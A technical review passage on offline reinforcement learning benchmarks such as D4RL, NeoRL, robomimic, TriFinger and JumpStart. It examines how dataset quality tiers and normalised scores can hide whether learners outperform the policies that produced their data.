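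| Method | Random data | Mediocre data | Optimal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, without restraint | Often good | Far behind BEAR | Fails |
| BCQ | Poor | Often close to a clone | Good |
| BEAR | Above the data's mean return | Best | Matches the source |

Kumar and colleagues say TD3 succeeds on random data because a random policy tries every action, which leaves few untried actions for TD3 to overestimate. Their plots show the data's mean return as a horizontal line, so readers can see whether a learned policy improved on the one that produced the data.

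All four researchers then helped create *D4RL*, which turned these conditions into public datasets in 2020. The tiers for its three main robots (the hopper, the walker and the half cheetah) are as follows, with dataset sizes from the first release.

| Tier | How the data arise | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A network with random initial weights acts | 1 million |
| Medium | SAC training stops early, and the partly trained policy acts | 1 million |
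| Medium-replay | The data contain everything the agent experienced until it reached the medium level | 200,920 for the hopper, about 101,000 for the others |
| Medium-expert | Expert and medium data in equal amounts | 2 million |
| Expert | A fully trained SAC agent acts | 1 million |

The meaning of "random" also changed. In the BEAR experiment, the data-collecting policy chose actions uniformly at random, whereas a network with random weights may consistently favour certain actions.

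D4RL was meant to move beyond data of this kind. It states that relying on robots controlled by reinforcement-learning agents "can give a misleading sense of progress", and adds mazes, human demonstrations, traffic control and simulated driving. It keeps the locomotion tiers for consistency with earlier work.

Researchers still use those tiers regularly. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* tests its method on nine of the locomotion datasets, and *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) uses the medium and medium-expert data for all three robots. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports results on D4RL, and *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, November 2026) called D4RL "still the default offline RL benchmark".

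### A score without the source

The expert-normalised score makes results comparable across robots, but it does not show whether a learner beat its source. For the hopper, a score of 0 corresponds to a return of −20.27 and a score of 100 to a return of 3,234.3. A learner with an average return of 1,500 therefore scores

100 × (1,500 + 20.27) / (3,234.3 + 20.27) = 46.7

The score is the same whether the learner has improved on its source or become worse.

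| Source's mean return | Source's D4RL score | Learner's return | Learner's D4RL score | Source-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 43.6 | 1,500 | 46.7 | 1.07 |
| 1,600 | 49.8 | 1,500 | 46.7 | 0.94 |

*D4RL* reports that offline algorithms match the source on expert data and outperform it on suboptimal data. But its result tables have no column for the source's return, so readers cannot check this claim from the tables alone. Adding one would be easy, because every dataset includes the recorded rewards and anyone can average them.

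The meaning of a score of 100 also varies between tasks. For the three locomotion robots, it is the performance of a trained SAC agent. For the kitchen tasks and the mazes with a four-legged robot, it is an estimate of the highest possible score. For the traffic tasks and the mazes with a simple moving ball, it is the performance of the hand-designed controller that collected the data. On the traffic data collected by that controller, a score above 100 therefore means that the learned policy outperformed the controller. On the traffic task where two roads merge, CQL scored 157.2, but behavioral cloning also reached 114.1. On a ring road, the best algorithm scored 76.2 and behavioral cloning scored −57.0.

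### What changes from one tier to the next

Tiers differ in several ways at once. According to figures from Li and colleagues, the mean score falls from 44.3 in the hopper's medium data to 15.0 in its medium-replay data. The medium-replay data also comes from many successive policies instead of one, and in the first release it has only a fifth as many transitions. A change in a learner's score could come from any of these differences.

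The same label also represents different levels of performance on different robots. D4RL's documentation describes the medium policy as about a third as good as the expert, but the medium data that Li and colleagues used have average scores of 40.7 for the half cheetah, 44.3 for the hopper and 62.0 for the walker. If we treat the expert's performance as the ceiling, an algorithm has much less room to improve on the walker's data than on the half cheetah's.

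Outside locomotion, the labels can confuse even specialists. In D4RL's kitchen tasks, a robot arm has to complete four steps, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. According to *D4RL*, some runs in the "partial" dataset complete the whole task, while no run in the "mixed" dataset does. Younis and colleagues reverse the two descriptions. Filtering could solve the task if the dataset contains complete runs, but otherwise the task requires stitching.

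A learner can score well above the mean of the medium-expert data just by telling its two halves apart, because one half comes from an expert policy and the other from a much weaker one. Every half cheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the two halves contain equal numbers of episodes, and the data's mean score of 64.4 is halfway between 40.7 for medium and 88.1 for expert. Filtered behavior cloning (BC) that kept the better half of the episodes and imitated them would be training on almost pure expert data. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, a clone of the expert data scored 92.9, while ATAC, a value-based method, scored 91.5 when trained on the medium-expert data with true rewards. ATAC beat the mean of its data by 27 points, but filtered BC could probably have done the same.

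For the hopper, equal numbers of medium and expert transitions contain different numbers of episodes. Medium episodes last 457 steps on average, so a million transitions contain almost 2,200 of them. An expert that stays upright for the full 1,000 steps supplies 1,000 episodes, a little under a third of the total. A filter that keeps the best half of the episodes would therefore include many medium ones, but the best quarter could all be expert episodes.

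Algorithms did not always manage even this. In the original tests, they generally performed about as well on medium-expert data as on medium data, except on the hopper. A high score on medium-expert data is therefore an achievement for an algorithm that has to stay near its data, but it is weak evidence that the algorithm can do more than filter.

### One improvement step is often enough

The choice of tiers can also favour one kind of algorithm. A one-step method improves on the source policy once. An iterative method estimates the values of the improved policy and improves it again, repeatedly, using the same data. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on D4RL.

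They tried three ways of taking the single step:

- They drew several actions from a clone of the source and chose the one with the highest estimated value.
- They maximised the estimated value, minus a penalty for departing from the clone.
- They cloned the data with extra weight on the better actions, as IQL does.

On 10 of 16 datasets, at least one of these beat the best score from the original D4RL tests, although in two of those ten both scores were close to zero. The comparison is not entirely fair. On the walker's medium data, the clone scored 6.6 in the original tests and 70.2 in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' tests. On the hopper's medium-expert data, the clones scored 111.9 and 48.1, respectively. Such large differences suggest that the researchers used different versions of the datasets, which D4RL's maintainers have revised under the same tier names.

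A second comparison avoids this problem. The researchers used their own code to run one-step, multi-step and iterative versions of the penalty method, trying six penalty strengths for each. The multi-step version finishes training its value estimates and policy before each new round, while the iterative version alternates between tiny updates of the two. The table shows averages over ten training runs and includes the clone from the first comparison.

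| Dataset | Clone | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah, medium | 42.1 | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker, medium | 70.2 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 49.8 | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Half cheetah, medium-expert | 60.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 93.6 | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 48.1 | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| Half cheetah, random | 2.2 | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
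| Walker, random | 0.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 2.6 | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

The one-step version was 8 to 29 points ahead of the better alternative on the medium data, and level or slightly ahead on the medium-expert data. Repeated improvement clearly helped only on random data for the half cheetah and the hopper.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons why repeated improvement can fail. As the policy moves away from the source, fewer recorded transitions are relevant to it, so its values become harder to estimate. Each round also reuses the same data, so the policy keeps selecting the same overestimated actions, and the value updates spread those errors further.

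They illustrate the second problem with a grid that has one good state, worth 1, and many bad states whose rewards vary randomly around −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the data contain four visits to a bad state, its average recorded reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a 16% chance of being above 0. Among 50 such states, about eight would have an average above 0. A one-step method is exposed to these errors too, but it values each action on the assumption that the source policy acts afterwards, and that policy does not favor the overrated states. An iterative method estimates the values of policies that favor those states.

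This pattern also appeared on the half cheetah. The value network that the iterative method used in training overestimated returns. Networks trained from scratch on separate data did not have the same upward bias, although their errors also grew as the policy moved away from the source.

A high D4RL score on locomotion is therefore weak evidence of stitching. This is consistent with Kostrikov and colleagues' finding that one-step methods do well on locomotion but very poorly in mazes. Average scores also depend on which quality tiers a researcher includes, since including random data can reverse the ranking of the algorithms.

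Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed the half cheetah's random and medium trajectories in different proportions to find where the ranking of the one-step and iterative methods changes. The one-step method overtook the iterative one with surprisingly little medium data. The mixtures show how the comparison changes with the proportion of medium data, while the two original tiers show only that the ranking changes somewhere between them.

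*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* revisited the question in September 2026, using TD3+BC to train a chain of policies. The first policy is kept near the recorded actions, each later one is kept near the policy before it, and only the last one is used in the final test. The researchers varied how strongly training favored actions with high value estimates throughout the chain. The table shows mean scores over the nine datasets, averaged over three ranges of this setting.

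| Method | Weak pursuit of value | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, one policy | 66.6 | 41.9 | 19.3 |
| Chain of four policies | 69.1 | 79.9 | 41.4 |

The chain of policies makes little difference at cautious settings but gives much better results at less cautious ones. It isn't clear that taking several small steps is the reason. In a control experiment, the later policies all stayed near the first policy instead of their immediate predecessors, and the average score was 0.7 points higher.

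Another possible explanation is that the value estimates use the first policy's actions, and that policy stays closer to the data than the single TD3+BC policy does at the same overall setting, while the last policy moves further away. This would fit the 2021 results, where value estimates were most useful when they were for a policy close to the source.

### Why researchers keep the fixed tiers

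Fixed tiers have considerable advantages. If two papers use the same dataset, a difference in their results cannot come from one of them having a better source. A shared dataset also makes it harder for researchers to choose, intentionally or not, a source that suits their algorithm, although they can still tune the algorithm to the benchmark.

Researchers also do not have to train a source policy before testing an algorithm, and they can measure the result accurately in a simulator. *D4RL* considers using real-world data but concludes that testing new policies on real systems would be hard to standardise, and that estimating their returns from recorded data was not yet reliable enough.

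Shared data also let researchers study the benchmark itself. Li and colleagues could test false rewards on dozens of datasets because the data already existed, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues made their mixtures without recording new data. Mixing data from any two tiers could produce a quality curve in the same way, though the mixtures would still change coverage along with quality. The tier labels are misleading mainly when researchers treat them as points on a quality scale and leave out the score of the policy that produced the data.

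### NeoRL and a stricter baseline

*NeoRL* (2021) aims to make benchmark data more realistic. Organisations usually collect real data with cautious policies, because exploring could be unsafe, and they often have little of it. NeoRL therefore uses narrower and smaller datasets, along with environments that include randomness. Besides the three robots, it covers industrial control, financial trading and energy management.

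For each robot, NeoRL provides datasets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trajectories from each of three policies, labelled low, medium and high quality. This separates the effects of data quality and quantity better than D4RL's medium-replay tier does, because researchers can change the amount of data while keeping the quality label fixed, or the reverse. Coverage may still change with quality, since the three policies can visit different states.

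NeoRL also uses a stricter baseline, the deterministic version of the source policy, which resembles the noise-free baseline in the Atari tests. Many of the tested algorithms failed to beat it on many of the datasets. These results are much less favourable than the usual D4RL results, but the difference could reflect the narrower data, which contain less evidence about better actions, the stricter baseline, which an algorithm cannot beat just by removing the source policy's noise, or both. Separating the two effects would require applying the same baseline to D4RL's wider data.

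NeoRL also includes separate test datasets, which researchers can use to estimate a policy's return before running it in the environment. *NeoRL* describes such offline evaluation as a great challenge for existing methods.

Researchers do not always use the whole NeoRL design. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) follows earlier studies in using only the three robots, selects the datasets with 1,000 trajectories, and reports the same normalised score as for D4RL. Used this way, NeoRL varies only the quality label, and the score again contains no information about the source.

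Gao and colleagues released its successor, NeoRL-2, in 2025, with seven datasets from seven simulated tasks. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) lists industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare among the benchmark's subjects, and describes long delays, outside disturbances and limited data as its main difficulties. Delays are a particular problem for value-based methods. If a change in a drug dose affects a patient only several steps later, the next recorded state gives little evidence of whether the change was good, and the learner may attribute the effect to a later action.

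NeoRL-2 has only one dataset per task, so it cannot show how a learner responds to data from a better or worse policy. It can be used to compare a learner directly with the policy that collected the data, and Gao and colleagues found that current methods often struggled to outperform that policy. More recent papers also rank algorithms against each other. The method in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* achieved the best result on four of the seven datasets and the highest total score, with TD3+BC the strongest of the earlier methods. Such a ranking can show progress even where the best algorithm is still worse than the policy that collected the data.

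### Suites that let users change the source

OGBench, a suite of goal-reaching tasks from 2024, names most of its datasets after how an agent collected them. Its "stitch" datasets, for example, contain only short journeys through a maze, so a learner has to combine several to reach a distant goal. Some robot-arm tasks have a "noisy" dataset as well as the standard one. Readers can tell more about what a learner must do from these labels than from "medium", but the labels are still fixed categories. Users who want other noise levels can change the public scripts that generate the data.

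Minari, a software library with 338 hosted datasets, gives users more ways to vary quality. The script used to create each dataset is public, and users can record a new version with a different policy, combine compatible datasets, or filter episodes by return. The library also stores the total reward of every episode, so users can easily calculate the source's mean return. A researcher could mix weak and expert data in steps of 10%, train a learner on each mixture, and plot its return against that of the source.

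Its ready-made locomotion datasets still come in fixed simple, medium and expert tiers. Younis and colleagues saved agents at different plateaus during training, and their medium agents were nearly as good as their experts. The next table shows the clone's score and the best score among four value-based methods: TD3+BC, AWAC (another form of weighted cloning), CQL and IQL. A score of 100 corresponds to the expert dataset's mean return.

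| Dataset | Clone | Best value-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah, simple | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| Half cheetah, medium | 95.2 | 95.9 |
| Hopper, simple | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 94.5 | 96.4 |
| Walker, simple | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| Walker, medium | 91.0 | 91.8 |

Minari's experts are also stronger than D4RL's. For the walker, the expert's return is 1.49 times that of D4RL's expert, so Minari's "medium" walker, which scores 91.0, would score about 136 on D4RL's scale, far better than D4RL's expert. The conversion is approximate because the simulator versions differ.

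The gains over the clone are unsurprisingly small on the medium data, which leave little room below the expert, but they are just as small on the simple data. The best value-based method gained 2.5 points over the clone on the simple walker data, whereas the one-step method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues gained 15.4 on D4RL's medium walker data. The two source policies had similar scores, each measured on its own suite's scale. Part of the difference may come from the algorithms' settings, which Younis and colleagues took from D4RL experiments without further tuning. But it could also come from the sources, because a policy that moves slowly and steadily produces different data from one that moves fast and often falls, even if both have the same average return.

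## Skilled and unskilled operators: human demonstrations and real robots

Almost all the weak data sources so far were programs acting in simulators. Many real logs come from people, who hesitate, miss a grasp and try again, or from physical robots, whose parts bend and whose sensors lag. Two benchmarks test whether the earlier results hold for such data. One compares human operators with machine agents, and the other runs the same policies in a simulator and on real robots.

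### Six operators and a simulated robot arm

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, introduced the robomimic datasets, which Bhargava and colleagues later used for their robot-arm tests. The simulated tasks are lifting a cube, moving a can into a bin, fitting a square nut onto a rod, passing a hammer between two arms, and assembling a frame to hang a tool on. The data come from three kinds of source:

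- Skilled operator: one experienced person, or a pair for the two-armed task, recorded at least 200 demonstrations per task.
- Six operators: two experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse") people recorded 300 demonstrations per task.
- Machine: for the cube and the can, the researchers saved an SAC agent at regular points in its training and recorded 300 runs from each saved version.

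The operators steered the arm with a smartphone while watching a video stream. Their grades reflect speed more than success. Better operators took an average of 143 steps to move the can and worse ones took 304, but all of these demonstrations complete the task. Because the success rate is already 100%, the human data can only be used to measure how much of that reliability a learner keeps.

Besides BC, BCQ and CQL, the study tested three methods that take account of time. BC-RNN is behavioural cloning with a memory of up to ten steps. HBC first predicts a state to reach soon, then the actions that lead there. IRIS extends HBC by using BCQ's value estimates to choose between possible target states. The table shows success rates in per cent.

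| Task and data | BC | BC-RNN | HBC | BCQ | CQL | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, machine | 65 | 71 | 47 | 91 | 64 | 96 |
| Cube, six operators | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 57 | 100 |
| Can, machine | 65 | 69 | 41 | 75 | 1 | 48 |
| Can, skilled operator | 95 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 38 | 100 |
| Can, six operators | 86 | 100 | 91 | 63 | 22 | 93 |
| Nut, skilled operator | 79 | 84 | 83 | 50 | 5 | 79 |
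| Nut, six operators | 53 | 78 | 61 | 14 | 1 | 53 |
| Hammer, skilled operators | 17 | 71 | 49 | 7 | 0 | 41 |
| Hammer, six operators | 11 | 65 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

BCQ beat both BC and BC-RNN on the machine data. On the human data it fell behind both, except on the cube task, which was too easy to show a difference. Most of the saved agents that produced the machine data never succeeded, and the last few succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, so BCQ's 91% success rate on the cube is higher than that of the best agents in its data. However, the recorded machine runs lasted 150 steps, while the learners had up to 400, and the scores are again the best found by testing throughout training.

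These datasets also differ in size and in how many of their runs succeeded. The machine-generated data for the can task has 585,000 transitions, mostly from failed runs, while the six operators supplied about 63,000, all from successful runs. If every run succeeds, the rewards only distinguish fast runs from slow ones. With CQL's discount factor of 0.99, an action that wastes one step lowers the value by 1%, which an error in the network's estimates can easily hide.

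A smaller experiment included the missing failures. One experienced operator moved the can from each of 100 starting positions twice, once placing it in the bin and once throwing it out of the robot's reach, so exactly 50% of the demonstrations succeeded. BC reached 64%, BC-RNN 70% and IRIS 75%, but BCQ reached only 45% and CQL 6%. BC-RNN succeeds almost every time when it trains on 100 good demonstrations alone, so discarding the failures would have nearly solved the task. A lack of failures therefore cannot fully explain the poor results of BCQ and CQL, although a lack of data still might.

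### What happens as operators get worse

Mandlekar and colleagues also trained on each grade of operator separately, with 100 demonstrations per grade, and on pairs of grades.

| Task and operators | Mean length in steps | BC | BC-RNN | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, better | 143 | 83 | 99 | 62 |
| Can, okay | 181 | 72 | 95 | 58 |
| Can, worse | 304 | 57 | 92 | 29 |
| Can, better and worse | 224 | 76 | 100 | 48 |
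| Nut, better | 185 | 59 | 66 | 32 |
| Nut, okay | 265 | 27 | 45 | 7 |
| Nut, worse | 357 | 22 | 39 | 5 |
| Nut, better and worse | 271 | 47 | 73 | 15 |

All three methods did worse when trained on demonstrations by less skilled operators. Adding 100 demonstrations by worse operators to the 100 by better ones raised BC-RNN's success rate on the nut task from 66% to 73%, but cut BCQ's from 32% to 15%. BCQ's success rate fell by a larger proportion than plain BC's, even though a value-based method should be able to ignore the poorer actions.

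Two further tests suggest that BCQ's value estimates were causing its failures. Mandlekar and colleagues gave BCQ the same kind of action model as BC, so that the only difference was that BC chose randomly among the model's suggested actions and BCQ chose by estimated value. On the skilled operator's can data, BC succeeded 95% of the time and this version of BCQ 32%, so choosing by estimated value was worse than choosing at random. In the other test, they switched on BCQ's second network, which adjusts the suggested actions. This usually helped on machine data, but on the same can data it cut BCQ's success rate from 89% to 8%.

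### How human error differs from added noise

Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that people are hard to learn from because their actions depend on more than the current situation, and because they differ in skill and strategy. Noise that a researcher adds independently at every step doesn't reproduce any of these properties.

Human errors also tend to persist. Suppose an operator tries to keep a tool on a line by correcting half of its offset at each step, but adds a random error each time. If the errors are independent, a clone with enough data also learns to correct half. Now suppose each error carries over 80% of the previous one, as when a hand drifts. An error that has just pushed the tool to the right is probably still pushing it that way, so the logged corrections are weak whenever the tool is on the right. The best-fitting clone then corrects only 7% of the offset per step, and more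 data do not help.

These errors average to zero, unlike the state-dependent noise in the synthetic environments, but they still distort the cloned policy. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) describe the effect as a spurious correlation between states and actions. They remove it with instrumental variables, a technique from econometrics, and report better results than BC on simulated control tasks.

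Operators may also solve the same task in different ways. If one goes around an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average of their actions leads straight into it. BC-RNN normally avoids this by predicting several possible actions with a probability for each. When Mandlekar and colleagues made it predict a single action, its success rate with the hammer fell from 65% to 27% on the six operators' data, but only from 71% to 69% on the skilled pair's. The much larger drop on the six operators' data is good evidence that they used conflicting strategies.

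Finally, an operator's choice may depend on something the dataset does not record, such as a plan or an earlier mistake. *Chain-of-Thought Predictive Control* (2023) makes the same point about route-searching programs, whose data contain the route but not the search. Suppose an operator always pauses for five steps to check a grasp before lifting. The recorded state is the same throughout, so five of the six actions recorded for that state are "wait". A clone that has no memory and takes the most common action will wait forever, but one that remembers the last few steps can learn when to lift. This may be why BC-RNN did so much better than BC on the longer tasks.

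In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents with a different family of imitation methods and also concluded that artificial demonstrations are "not a good proxy for human data". Omi and colleagues have since examined more broadly whether results transfer from one kind of data source to another. Researchers still use the six operators' data to test new offline methods, as in *RoMAN-Flow* (2026).

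### The same policies in simulation and on hardware

In the TriFinger benchmark, programs generate the data, but they run on real robots. The TriFinger robot has three arms that handle a cube inside a bowl-shaped arena. In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) trained expert policies in simulation, then recorded those policies both in a simulator and on six real robots. In the pushing task, the cube has to end within 2 cm of a target. In the lifting task, the robot has to hold the cube in the air at a given position and angle.

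Each pushing dataset contains 16 hours of behaviour, and each lifting dataset contains 20 hours. The "half weak" data combine equal numbers of runs by the expert and by a weaker policy with noisy actions. The "mixed" data come from versions of the agent saved during training. The table shows success rates in per cent, including the success rate of the source that produced each dataset. The lifting results use settings that the researchers tuned on the simulated half-weak data.

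| Task and data | Where | Source | BC | CRR | AWAC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, expert | Simulator | 95 | 83 | 94 | 92 | 88 | 3 |
| Push, expert | Robot | 92 | 74 | 87 | 80 | 75 | 54 |
| Push, half weak | Simulator | 53 | 53 | 88 | 83 | 66 | 17 |
| Push, half weak | Robot | 51 | 48 | 84 | 69 | 68 | 14 |
| Push, mixed | Simulator | 76 | 53 | 9 | 84 | 69 | 2 |
| Push, mixed | Robot | 49 | 29 | 30 | 61 | 66 | 2 |
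| Lift, expert | Simulator | 87 | 80 | 84 | 84 | 80 | 1 |
| Lift, expert | Robot | 66 | 28 | 54 | 31 | 48 | 0 |
| Lift, half weak | Simulator | 50 | 47 | 69 | 54 | 64 | 0 |
| Lift, half weak | Robot | 40 | 9 | 29 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| Lift, mixed | Simulator | 68 | 1 | 20 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Lift, mixed | Robot | 42 | 0 | 18 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For pushing, CRR, AWAC and IQL all beat the half-weak source both in simulation and on the real robot. For lifting, the same three algorithms beat that source in simulation, but none matched it on the robot. No algorithm matched the source on the mixed lifting data in either setting, so having many policies in the data did not help here, unlike on Atari.

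As with D4RL's medium-expert data, an algorithm may beat the half-weak source just by filtering out the weak runs, so Gürtler and colleagues also trained on the expert half alone. On the real pushing task, CRR scored 78% with the expert half and 84% with the weak runs added, so the weak runs did not hurt it. On the real lifting task, adding the weak runs lowered the success rate from 37% to 29% for CRR, from 30% to 15% for IQL and from 36% to 12% for AWAC, so discarding them would have worked better. The researchers conclude that these algorithms still behave much like BC.

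Sensor noise explains little of the gap between simulator and robot. As the researchers raised the simulated noise up to twice the level measured on the robot, both the expert and the learners got worse only slowly. The simulator already included delays, so the researchers suspect that the gap comes from the complicated contact between the soft fingertips and the cube, and from the bending of the robot's parts.

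The real lifting data also contained better behaviour than the expert's success rate suggests. The cube reached the target pose at some point in 87% of the expert's runs, but was there at the end in only 66%. A learner that combined the successful parts could in principle have beaten the expert, but the best result with any settings was 57%.

### Robots that learn from their own attempts

More recent experiments on real robots are more encouraging. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a large model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Their method, RECAP, alternates between collecting data and training offline:

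1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. A value network learns to predict the number of steps left until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. Each recorded action gets a "positive" or "negative" label, depending on how the outcome compares with the prediction.
4. The policy learns from all the data with this label as an extra input. In use, it always receives the "positive" label.

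The value network estimates the results of the policies that produced the data, so each round resembles a one-step method.

Folding T-shirts and shorts provides the clearest comparison with the initial data-collecting policy. The robots collected 300 runs in each of two rounds, without human corrections. The first round raised the success rate to over 90%, and after both rounds the robots completed about 50% more successful folds per hour than with the initial policy. In a stricter test, the shirt started in a position from which the initial policy often failed to fold it with the collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 runs each, the new policy succeeded 97% of the time.

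These are real gains over the source, but they do not come from a single fixed log, because the improved policy collected the data for the second round. The gains were larger on harder tasks, with RECAP more than doubling successes per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry. However, the training data for its full version also included human corrections, so those gains do not show what the robots could have learned from their own behaviour alone.

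RECAP had several advantages over the methods in the robomimic tests. Its rewards penalised every step, which favoured faster runs, and its data included the robot's own failures. The robot's own runs came from a policy with the same inputs as the learner, so the actions in them did not depend on a person's unrecorded plans.

Two studies use data from fleets of robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method for sharing runs by different versions of a policy, without new expert demonstrations. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea. A policy cloned from successful human demonstrations averaged 0.76, where 1 is complete success. Offline training with values raised the average to 0.88, and further training on newly collected data raised it to 0.95.

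The offline learner also trained on failed runs by earlier policies and recordings in which people deliberately explored failures. The gain of 0.12 therefore reflects both learning values and having more data. It is also measured against a clone of the demonstrations, not against the mixture of people and policies that produced the full dataset.

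## Scoring every dataset against its own source: 160,000 training runs

Results on D4RL and on real robots often omit how well the policy that produced the data performed. In *JumpStart*, published in September 2026, Omi and colleagues score every trained policy against its source dataset. They used nearly a million GPU-hours to train 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. On their source-normalised scale, 1 is the dataset's mean return, so a policy that scores above 1 outperformed the recorded behaviour.

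### Ten algorithms with up to 200 settings each

Half of the datasets come from Minari's simulated robots and mazes, and the other half cover 57 Atari games. Omi and colleagues recorded the Atari data themselves, with 100,000 transitions per game from one trained agent, compared with 50 million per agent in the DQN Replay Dataset. They left five games out of the analysis.

Seven of the ten algorithms are BC, filtered BC, BCQ, CQL, IQL, Decision Transformer (DT) and ReBRAC, a refined version of TD3+BC. The other three imitate without using rewards. ACT (action chunking with transformers) predicts a short sequence of actions at once, while VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy can represent several ways of acting in the same state. Only BC, filtered BC, BCQ, CQL and DT ran on Atari.

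For most combinations of algorithm and dataset, the researchers tried about 200 configurations of settings such as the learning rate. They tested the final policy from each run over 100 episodes and reported the average score of the best quarter of configurations. For filtered BC, one of the settings is the share of trajectories to discard, from 0% to 90%, so its reported score favors the shares that turned out to work best in testing.

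The study summarises results with two statistics. The *interquartile mean* is the average score after dropping the highest and lowest quarters. The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall below 1, counting scores above 1 as no shortfall. It does not measure the distance to an optimal policy. A learner that matched every source would have a gap of 0, the best possible value, so only the interquartile means and the individual scores can show improvement on the source.

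### Who exceeds the source

The table shows interquartile means for five of the algorithms.

| Collection | Datasets | BC | Filtered BC | BCQ | IQL | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo robots | 28 | 1.020 | 1.028 | 1.017 | highest of all | 1.035 |
| AntMaze (four-legged robot) | 6 | 0.222 | 0.246 | 0.499 | 0.570 | 0.878 |
| PointMaze (moving ball) | 8 | 0.188 | 0.223 | 0.283 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
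| Adroit (robotic hand) | 12 | 0.573 | 0.691 | 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.605 |
| Kitchen | 3 | 1.735 | 1.692 | 0.161 | 1.533 | 2.129 |
| Atari | 52 | 0.953 | 0.986 | 0.052 | not tested | not tested |

On the MuJoCo robots, most tuned methods, including plain cloning, score between about 1.02 and 1.04, so they typically match the source. But the interquartile mean leaves out the datasets with the seven lowest and seven highest scores, which removes the largest gains, so the results on individual datasets are more informative.

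| Dataset | BC | Filtered BC | BCQ | IQL | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, simple | 1.935 | 1.940 | 1.819 | 1.936 | 1.927 |
| Inverted pendulum, medium | 1.587 | 1.689 | 11.130 | 11.130 | 1.504 |
| Swimmer, medium | 0.999 | 1.094 | 1.187 | 1.131 | 1.170 |
| Humanoid standing up, expert | 0.191 | 0.207 | 0.273 | 0.785 | 0.956 |
| AntMaze, large-diverse | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.288 | 0.322 | 0.804 |
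| Kitchen, partial | 2.581 | 2.262 | 0.334 | 2.436 | 2.949 |

IQL nearly doubled its source's score on the simple hopper data, but so did BC, which ignores rewards, so rewards cannot explain the gain. The dataset's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Simple*, lists 999,206 steps in 1,952 episodes, so the source lasted an average of about 512 of the 1,000 steps allowed per episode. A policy that hopped no better but never fell would score about 1.95, which is close to BC's result. Denoising is a likely explanation, because a policy that averages out small errors in the source's actions may fall less often.

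This also changes the meaning of the result from Younis and colleagues on the same data, where the value-based methods hardly improved on the clone's score of 83.4. If their clone was about as good as the one in *JumpStart*, the source scored only about 43 on that scale. In that case, both the clone and the value-based methods improved greatly on the source, and imitation alone was enough to do so.

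The inverted pendulum is the study's best evidence for value learning. The task awards one point for each step that a pole stays balanced on a cart. According to Farama Foundation's *Medium*, the recorded data contain 99,075 steps in 1,040 episodes, or about 95 steps per episode out of a possible 1,000. On the study's scale, which subtracts the few points a random policy earns, a perfect run scores about 11. BCQ, IQL and ReBRAC all reached 11.13, which is almost certainly the maximum. BC scored 1.587, or about 150 steps. Filtering barely helped, probably because few or none of the recorded runs lasted much longer than the average.

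Every step earns the same reward, so rewards alone do not distinguish good actions from bad ones. The useful information is when each episode ends, and value updates carry that information back to the states before a fall. The learner can then link recoveries from different short runs into one long run. A survival gain like this should be checked with the false-reward test of Li and colleagues, which *JumpStart* does not include.

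Other gains over the clone are weaker evidence, because a method can beat a simple clone just because the clone imitates poorly. In the large AntMaze, IQL scored 0.322 against BC's 0.004, but this was only a third of the source's level, and ACT reached 0.804 without using rewards. In a table that omitted the source's score, IQL's gain would look like a clear success for reinforcement learning. ACT may do well because it commits to several actions at a time, which gives small errors fewer chances to start growing. It also did about as well as the value-based methods, or better, on the swimmer and the humanoid.

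PointMaze has the opposite problem, because no method came close to its source on average. The source follows a planned route and, as Farama Foundation's *Large* describes, adds random noise to its actions. A clone could in principle do better by removing the noise. The scoring may partly explain the poor results. In the large maze with rewards only at the goal, BC scored 0.024 in *JumpStart* but 42.3 out of 100 in the tests by Younis and colleagues, who used different reference returns.

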